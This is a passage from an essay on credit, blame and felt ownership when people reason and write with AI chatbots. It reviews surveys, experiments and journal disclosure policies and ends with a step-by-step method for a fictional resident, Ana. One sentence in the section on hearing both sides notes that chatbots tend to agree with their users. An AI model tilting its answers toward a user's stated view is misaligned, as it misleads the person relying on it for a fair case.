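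Being able to explain an argument can't be enough for authorship, because the chatbot could probably explain the five steps better than Ana. Pennock argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (2026) that even AI systems that do research independently cannot be authors, because we cannot hold them morally responsible for what they contribute. So Ana is the right person to question about the argument, even when the chatbot would answer better.

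### Full blame, less credit

In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue that using AI makes credit harder to earn without making blame easier to escape. A person can deserve blame for a bad result just by being careless, but to deserve credit for a good one they must put in effort, show talent or make some sacrifice. For example, someone who publishes a chatbot's article after a quick glance deserves blame if it is false, but very little credit if it is excellent.

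Even without AI, we blame people for failing at some tasks that earn them no credit when they succeed. We blame a driver who causes a crash by looking at a phone, but we do not admire one who arrives safely. AI makes this asymmetry matter more because it lets people get good results with little effort in work that used to earn them credit, such as writing and analysis.

The argument justifies full blame only for mistakes that reasonable care would have prevented. Ana could have looked up who uses the buses. She is harder to blame for not noticing that the chatbot judged fairness by how poorer residents do as a group, because nothing on the screen showed that this was a choice.

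Porsdam Mann and colleagues had ChatGPT produce a brainstorming document for their article, used some of its themes in the manuscript they wrote, and disclosed this. By their own standard, they deserve less credit for those themes than for turning them into an argument.

### Does a model trained on one's own writing restore credit?

Some of the same researchers tested whether the public agrees. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore between July and September 2023. Each read about Robin, a fictional blogger who skims a post and then publishes it. In different versions of the story, Robin had written the post without AI, generated it with a standard language model, or generated it with a "personalised" model trained further on Robin's own writing. The post turned out to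 be helpful to many people or full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved from 0 to 100.

The table gives the difference, in points, from Robin's rating for writing without AI. Bold marks the differences that were statistically significant.

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
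|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | **−18.5** | −4.2 | **+11.4** | **+13.2** |
| United States | **−24.7** | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | **−11.8** | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

The researchers discarded Singapore's no-AI groups because of a programming error, but could still compare the two models there. Robin got 17.6 points more credit with the personalised model in both Singapore and the United States, and 14.3 points more in Britain. In China the gain was only 5.1 points, which was not significant.

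Robin may have received slightly less credit for writing with the personalised model than for writing without AI, though Earp and colleagues say the credit was about the same. Ratings with the model were 4 to 7 points lower in all three countries, and only about 75 people read each version in Britain and the United States, too few to reliably detect a difference that small.

The Americans and Chinese gave roughly the blame ratings the theory predicts, while the British were harsher and blamed Robin more for using either model. One American wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." Robin's skim was careless in every version, so the experiment cannot show how people would judge someone who checked an AI's work thoroughly and still missed an error.

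It is also unclear what the extra credit was for. Several participants thought the personalised model's post reflected Robin's earlier ideas, but the story did not say whether the useful points had already appeared in Robin's writing. A model trained on Ana's emails could produce an argument for the charge in her tone, using reasons she had never considered. She would then have a better claim to the style than to the reasons. Draxler and colleagues detected no increase in users' sense of ownership when GPT-3 was personalised, so outsiders may give users extra credit for personalisation even when the users feel no more ownership.

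The effect on credit also seems to apply to art. *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* reports two studies in which 774 British participants judged identical paintings with different stories about how the artist had made them. Artists again got more credit if the AI was personalised to them.

### Feeling less responsible

People who use AI may not judge their own responsibility the way others judge Robin's. In *Delegated Minds* (Rose, Coors and Weinmann, 2026), 138 people completed a writing task either alone or with a GPT-based assistant. Those with the assistant felt less in control of the text, less invested in it and less familiar with it. Pierce, Kostova and Dirks described control, investment and familiarity as the three routes to ownership. The assistant's users also felt that the text was a poorer match for who they were. They felt less ownership of the text as a result,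 and less responsibility for it.

Rose and colleagues found that felt ownership "fully mediates" the effect on responsibility. After adjusting for how much ownership people felt, they detected no further effect of using the assistant on how responsible people felt. This suggests that people feel less responsible for AI-assisted text because it feels less like theirs. But the experiment varied only whether people used the assistant, not how much ownership they felt, so both feelings could instead follow from a judgement that the assistant had done most of the work. With 138 people, the study could also have missed a modest direct effect.

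Either way, people who write with AI feel less responsible for the text, yet other people blamed Robin at least about as much for an AI's disinformation as for Robin's own. Someone who feels little responsibility for a text may also check it less carefully, and that carelessness would make them blameworthy. *Delegated Minds* did not test whether this happens.

### The same defence in different settings

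When a president gives a speech, most of the audience knows that speechwriters drafted it and may have supplied its best arguments. Few people feel deceived, because they are listening to learn what the president will do and why, and giving the speech commits the president to it regardless of who wrote it. If someone objects that the president didn't write the speech, "I stand behind every word" is a complete defence. It would not be a defence in a writing competition, where entrants are judged on their own writing.

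Scholars compete partly through the papers that carry their names. Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Provenance Problem* that credit for ideas affects who gets jobs, promotions and funding. Concealed ghostwriting was a scandal in medicine long before chatbots. Court documents released in 2009 showed that the drug company Wyeth had paid a firm to draft journal articles favourable to its hormone treatments, and that academics had then signed them as their own. Even if those academics could have defended every word, readers would still have been misled about who had done the work and who had paid for it.

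The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added a section on AI in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). According to ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should not accept a chatbot as an author, because it cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. Authors must say how they used AI, and hiding it may count as misconduct. These rules mainly treat an author as someone who can answer for the work, and they require disclosure so that readers can judge credit for themselves.

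Other journals also restrict where the ideas may come from. The Chinese journal 消费经济 (Consumer Economics) requires authors to work out the theoretical claims, reasoning and conclusions independently, 科学网 reported in August 2026. A scholar who took an argument from a chatbot, understood it fully and disclosed this would still break that rule. JAMA, the American medical journal, lets authors use AI to prepare research manuscripts if they disclose it, but since August it has barred them from using AI to draft opinion pieces or letters, according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026). Editors had noticed a surge of such pieces, often from people with no expertise in the topic.

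JAMA forbids AI drafting in opinion articles, the same kind of article for which The Wall Street Journal defended it. The newspaper published Druckenmiller's opinion because it was his, much as an audience listens to a president, whereas JAMA wants insight that the writer has worked out. Who did the work matters even more for literary prizes. *Which Hunt?* (Chua, 2026) contrasts the newspaper's reaction with the treatment of Thélyson Orélien's debut novel, which lost its place in the running for a major prize after critics used AI detectors on it, although Orélien denied using AI.

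A defence based on convention works only if the audience knows the convention, and newspaper readers in 2026 did not agree on one. Some read a guest article as a speech and others as the writer's own essay, which helps to explain why the same admission seemed trivial to some and damning to others. The Washington Post's confirmation rule had removed the doubt for its own guest writers, so Schnell could not appeal to what prominent people usually do.

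What Ana says at the meeting is closer to a speech than to a journal article, because her neighbours mainly want to know what she supports and why. But if one of them praises her for working it all out, she should mention the chatbot. She would lose some admiration, but the case for the charge would be just as strong. In *So yeah it was written using AI*, Hubert (2026) complains that readers had begun to treat a high score on an AI detector as a refutation of an article's argument.

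### What a disclosure can report

Few scholars seem to disclose their use of AI. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that 70 percent of 5,114 journals had AI policies, most of which required disclosure. Yet of the about 75,000 papers published since 2023 that they analysed in full text, only 76 explicitly disclosed AI use. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals*, found disclosures in 5.7 percent of 25,114 manuscripts, whereas earlier studies had put AI use at 28 to 76 percent. Some researchers may stay silent because they are unsure of the rules. In a survey described by Heaton (2026), in *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*, 74 percent were unclear about when they should disclose. Earp and colleagues point out that the credit-blame asymmetry also gives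 authors a motive for silence, because admitting to AI use can reduce their credit without reducing their share of any blame.

Even an author who wants to disclose everything may be unable to. People often misremember which ideas came from a chatbot. Saved chats can help with that, but no log shows where the chatbot got those ideas. Earp, Yuan and colleagues imagine a scholar who types fragments of an argument into a chatbot and gets back a paragraph that seems to say exactly what the scholar meant. The paragraph closely follows an obscure 1975 paper by someone called Smith, which the scholar has never read. If the scholar had uploaded Smith's paper, or the chatbot had found it through a search, someone could trace the connection. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) explains that language models keep no record linking what they write to the documents they learned from, so if the idea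 came from the model's training, probably nobody could trace it.

In this case, the scholar gets credit for an idea they did not have, and Smith gets none. Publishing every prompt and reply would correct the first problem but not the second. Readers are also worse off, because if a critic found an error in Smith's paper in 1978, nobody reading the new version would know to look for the criticism.

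Smith's claim is uncertain, however, because a single obscure paper has only a faint influence on a model, which might have produced the same paragraph if she had never written hers. The blog post *Academia Tracks Priority, Not Provenance* (2025) argues that academic credit follows who published an idea first, not whose work influenced whom. If so, the scholar can help Smith get credit without tracing her influence on the model, by searching for earlier versions of the argument and citing any they find. Such a search is feasible, though it can miss an obscure paper. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* similarly makes humans responsible for citing the sources that an AI leaves out.

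Views on how much AI use to disclose have changed with experience. In 2023 Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommended attaching the prompts and the AI's text to every submission. Two years later, three of them and a fourth author published *The Provenance Problem*, which calls a complete record impractical. A day's work can involve hundreds of prompts, and scholars may think less freely if they know others will read them all. The paper instead offers a sample statement warning that ChatGPT's training data may have included similar published work. That is true of almost any text written with ChatGPT, so readers learn little from the statement about the particular text they are reading.

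Ana could be more specific: "I asked a chatbot whether the city should introduce the charge. It gave me the conclusion and the reasons, and I put them in my own words. I haven't looked up the figures on bus use or asked for the case against." She can know all of this is true, but she can't say how far the chatbot changed her mind, because she was undecided when she asked and doesn't know what she would think now if it had argued the other way.

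## Which ways of working with AI keep the reasoning one's own?

Ana could have filled two of the gaps in that disclosure in one evening by looking up who uses the buses and asking the chatbot for the case against the charge. Researchers and designers have proposed many other changes to how people work with AI, usually promising that the changes preserve "ownership". Some make people feel that the result is theirs, some lead them to contribute more of it, and some help them understand the argument, whoever supplied it. A method that does one of these well may not help with the others.

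### Writing longer prompts

Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, asked each of 32 people for four very short stories, each about three given nouns. Participants wrote one story themselves, and GPT-3.5 wrote the other three from their prompts, which had to be 3 words, 50 to 100 words, or 150 to 200 words long. The stories were also supposed to be 150 to 200 words, so the longest prompt was about as long as the story. Participants then rated each story and the work it had taken, on scales from 1 to 7.

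| What the participant wrote | Felt ownership | Mental demand | Story quality | Minutes spent writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 3-word prompt | 1.96 | 1.31 | 5.00 | 5.1 |
| A prompt of 50–100 words | 3.95 | 2.78 | 5.50 | 4.2 |
| A prompt of 150–200 words | 4.65 | 3.91 | 5.34 | 8.4 |
| The whole story | 6.31 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 9.6 |

People felt more ownership the more they wrote, and they had some reason to, because those who wrote more had usually contributed more of the story. Of the 64 longer prompts, 60 contained at least part of the plot. The other 4 gave only instructions, such as to use words a child would understand.

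Reasons play the same role in an argument as plot does in a story. A hundred words from Ana about the traffic she sees and the night-shift cleaner who has no bus would have given the chatbot some of her own reasons to build on, but a hundred words about tone and format would not. Joshi and Vogel tested only stories, and they caution that the best prompt length may differ for essays.

Longer prompts soon stop being worth the effort. The longest ones saved people about a minute compared with writing the story themselves, felt about as demanding, and still left ownership 1.7 points lower. In a second experiment, with 34 people, raising the minimum prompt length to 175 or 200 words did not increase ownership further or bring the stories closer to the prompts. One participant complained that ChatGPT was "just washing away your work". Anyone with that much to say about a city-centre charge should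 probably write the case themselves.

Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, tried making short prompts tiresome to send, since few people would put up with a minimum length. Twenty-nine participants had to hold down the submit button for up to a minute or push a slider up and down as many as 225 times. The penalty shrank with every word they typed and disappeared at 150 words. Both versions led to longer prompts, a stronger sense of ownership, and more frustration than an ordinary button. But everyone used the ordinary button first, so some of the rise in ownership may have come from participants growing more interested in the task.

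Some of the feeling of ownership may also have come from effort that contributed nothing. One participant said the slider created "a slightly deeper connection since I sort of had to work for it". If so, a company could raise its ownership ratings by giving users unnecessary work.

Joshi and Vogel then repeated the experiment with 30 new people and had an AI suggest ways to expand the prompt whenever someone stopped typing. The suggestions were questions, such as how the characters' relationship influences the story. With the slider or the delayed button, the typical prompt grew to about 150 words, over 100 more than in the first experiment, yet people felt no more ownership. Joshi and Vogel think ownership may have plateaued, or that mental effort may matter more than length, since the questions made prompts longer without making them feel more demanding to write. This compares two separate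 experiments with about 30 people each, so a modest gain could have gone unnoticed. Another possible reason is that the AI, rather than the writer, had picked what to expand on, such as the characters' relationship.

### Suggestions in one's own style

Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) tested two features now common in writing tools in *Who Owns the Text?*. The 176 participants wrote an email without AI, a project proposal with an AI that suggested one sentence at a time, and a cover letter with similar suggestions from "Emma", an AI introduced as a style and tone coach. For half the participants, the AI imitated the style of a writing sample they had supplied beforehand.

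Felt ownership was about 1 point lower on a 7-point scale for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Presenting the AI as a coach evidently did not prevent the loss. It is impossible to say whether it helped a little, because only the cover letter had a coach, and people may feel differently about cover letters anyway.

Matching suggestions to the writer's style did raise the feeling of ownership by 0.43 points, but people with matched suggestions also took about five percentage points more of their text from the AI. Zhang and colleagues see this as a good sign, because people could use more of the AI's help and still feel that the text expressed them. That seems fair for the phrasing of a cover letter, but it is worrying for an argument, because people felt more ownership even though they had written a smaller share of the text.

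Matching a writer's style can therefore probably make them feel more ownership of a text even when the AI supplies the argument. The AI's style profile covered features like tone, formality and sentence structure, but not the writer's beliefs. Zhang and colleagues suggest a "rephrase in my voice" button for writers who like an idea but not its wording. With that button, Ana could do in a second what took her a week, but she would skip the thinking that went with it.

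Handing over a writing sample may itself make people feel more involved, so some of the gain in the experiment may not have come from style. Style matching might also make it harder to remember where ideas came from, because many people in Zindulka and colleagues' memory experiment used writing style as a clue, and a good imitation would remove that clue.

### Starting alone

The most common advice for increasing what people contribute is to start without the AI. *Ideas Are a Dime a Dozen with GenAI* describes a test of this at the fashion company H&M Group. According to Nordqvist's *Starting an idea without AI changed employees' sense of ownership* (2026), a team led by Moran Lazar asked 403 employees for ideas about using shop space more sustainably. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o throughout, to start with it and finish alone, or to start alone and then use it. Everyone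 had 15 minutes to come up with ideas and another 15 to choose one and explain it.

Employees who spent some of the time working alone felt more ownership of the final idea, especially if they worked alone first. The researchers call this a "spark effect". Those who felt more ownership were also more willing to promote the idea within the company, though Nordqvist points out that this was only what they said straight afterwards.

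Ownership depended on more than whether the person or the AI went first. Some employees took an idea from the AI and made it more their own by adding what they knew about the business. Others started with their own idea, let the AI develop it into something more complete but more generic, and felt less ownership as a result. Starting alone guarantees that the first idea is the person's, but the later reasoning may still come from the AI, which is also why an outline did so little for people who then had an AI write the draft.

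### Keeping the AI to questions and comments

People can limit this dilution by not letting the AI rewrite their work. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), 486 people developed ideas either without help or with one of four versions of an AI. The versions that asked questions or offered tips improved the ideas without reducing ownership or making the ideas more alike. The version that rewrote people's ideas also improved them, but it reduced ownership and made the ideas more alike.

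In *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025), 22 students revised essays in Microsoft Word, sometimes with an AI chat window and sometimes with a tool that attached short AI comments to particular passages. When correcting grammar and style, students pasted an average of 199 words at a time from the chat and 35 from the comments, and they changed 22.5 percent of the essay with the chat, compared with 6.8 percent with the comments. One student said of the chat, "I kind of just copy-pasted the whole revised essay," but reported having "had to actually think about changes I wanted to apply" with the comments.

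Students felt more ownership and control with the comments, but found them more work. They were revising other people's sample essays, however, so they could feel ownership only of the revision. The results were also less clear for the task most like reasoning, improving an essay's structure and argument. Students still pasted less at a time from the comments, but there was no detectable difference in how much of the essay they changed. A comment can also supply a new reason, which the student has still taken from the AI even if they type it in by hand.

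The users interviewed for *PeerPen* could accept, edit or reject each of the AI's changes. They felt that a reply was theirs if they had decided what it should express and had the final say on how to express it. On this view, a person can take much of the wording from an AI, as long as the person decides what to say.

### Stating a view first

None of these experiments tested whether people understood an argument better. The usual advice for understanding an argument is to state one's own view before asking the AI, have it argue both sides, and restate the argument without help. The evidence for each practice is mostly indirect.

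Writing down a view first makes people do some thinking before they see a fluent answer, and gives them something to compare with what they think afterwards. Joshi and Vogel cite a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which making people wait for an AI's suggestions led them to think more analytically and rely on the AI less. But people can wait without forming a view, and a view stated first can be easy to give up. The analysts abandoned 60 percent of the preferences that Claude opposed. Some of them may have been right to switch, and because they had stated a preference, they could see that they had switched.

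This method can slightly lower the quality of the answer. The clinicians Bjerre discusses scored three points lower when they gave their diagnosis before the AI did than when the AI went first, though with so few clinicians the difference may be due to chance. If the difference is real, a patient would reasonably want the AI to go first. But nobody can score Ana's opinion of the charge in the same way, so she has less to lose by going first herself.

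### Hearing both sides

Asking for both sides can bring out reasons that a one-sided answer omits, which careful reading of that answer alone cannot do. Ana could gain from this. In the earlier example, which used invented figures, the better side's case had a 90 percent chance of convincing her and the worse side's had an 80 percent chance, so a single convincing case for a side chosen by a coin flip raised her confidence in that side only from 50 to about 53 percent.

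If she asks for both cases, she will find both convincing 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent of the time, and should stay at 50 percent. But 26 percent of the time only one will convince her, and the probability that it is the better side is then

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69 percent.

In the remaining 2 percent, neither convinces her. The calculation assumes that hearing one case does not affect how she responds to the other. Even when both convince her, she still learns that she would have been just as impressed by the opposite answer.

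Both cases may still leave out the same consideration. A chatbot could argue for and against the charge only in terms of lost time and never mention air pollution. Ana would have to ask separately which choices both cases depend on. Trying another company's chatbot might help too. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?*, the researcher Meincke recommends using several models for more variety when brainstorming, though this is advice and not the result of a trial.

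The first two methods can also interfere with each other. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so if Ana types her view into the chat before asking for both sides, she may get a strong case for it and a weak one against. She would do better to write her view on paper first.

Even together, the two methods may not be enough to keep the reasoning one's own. In a study by Yu, Tu and colleagues, undergraduates took a position and heard other people's views before writing their policies, but in most sessions the students contributed little to the final argument. The AI-written policy on the last screen may have undone any benefit of the earlier steps.

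### Restating the argument unaided

Restating an argument from memory quickly exposes gaps that people can miss when they reread it. An experiment by Eleftheriou and colleagues offers some indirect support, since "future-self explanations" helped people judge their own understanding, though guided hints taught people more.

But Ana could restate the argument fluently without understanding it, so she also needs to try it on a new case, such as the shopkeeper's Sunday mornings.

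People who had put an AI's idea into their own sentence usually remembered the idea as theirs, so the better Ana restates the argument in her own words, the more likely she is to forget who supplied it. She should note the source of each reason before she starts restating them.

### Ana's evening again

All this takes longer than typing one question, and it would be absurd for a routine email. It makes more sense for a view that someone intends to defend in public. If Ana could have the evening again, she might do the following:

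1. Before opening the chatbot, she writes on paper that she is undecided, that the traffic is dreadful, and that she worries about the night-shift cleaner. This serves provenance, because she will later know what she brought to the argument.
2. In two separate chats, she asks for the strongest case for the charge and the strongest case against it, without revealing her worry. This serves endorsement, since she can now reflect on reasons that the original answer left out.
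3. She asks what both cases take for granted, and learns that they judge fairness by how poorer residents do as a group. She decides that this is not good enough and adds an exemption for people who start work before the buses run. This also serves endorsement, and the exemption is hers by provenance too.
4. She looks up who uses the buses in her city. This serves answerability, because a neighbour may ask. If the figures are bad, she drops the claim that poorer residents need not lose out.
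5. She marks which reasons came from the chatbot, closes it, and the next day writes out the case from memory. Then she works out what it implies for Sunday mornings. This serves understanding. The work should also increase her felt ownership, which is welcome but proves nothing.
6. She asks the chatbot to question her draft without rewriting it, and answers the questions herself. This serves felt authorship, and this time the feeling will be largely accurate for the wording and the exemption, though not for the point about unpaid delay.
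7. At the meeting, she uses her notes to say who supplied what. This serves declared authorship: "The point about delay came from a chatbot. The exemption is my idea, and I've checked the bus figures."

She may arrive with a less polished case than the chatbot's and be less sure that she is right. She may even have decided to oppose the charge.
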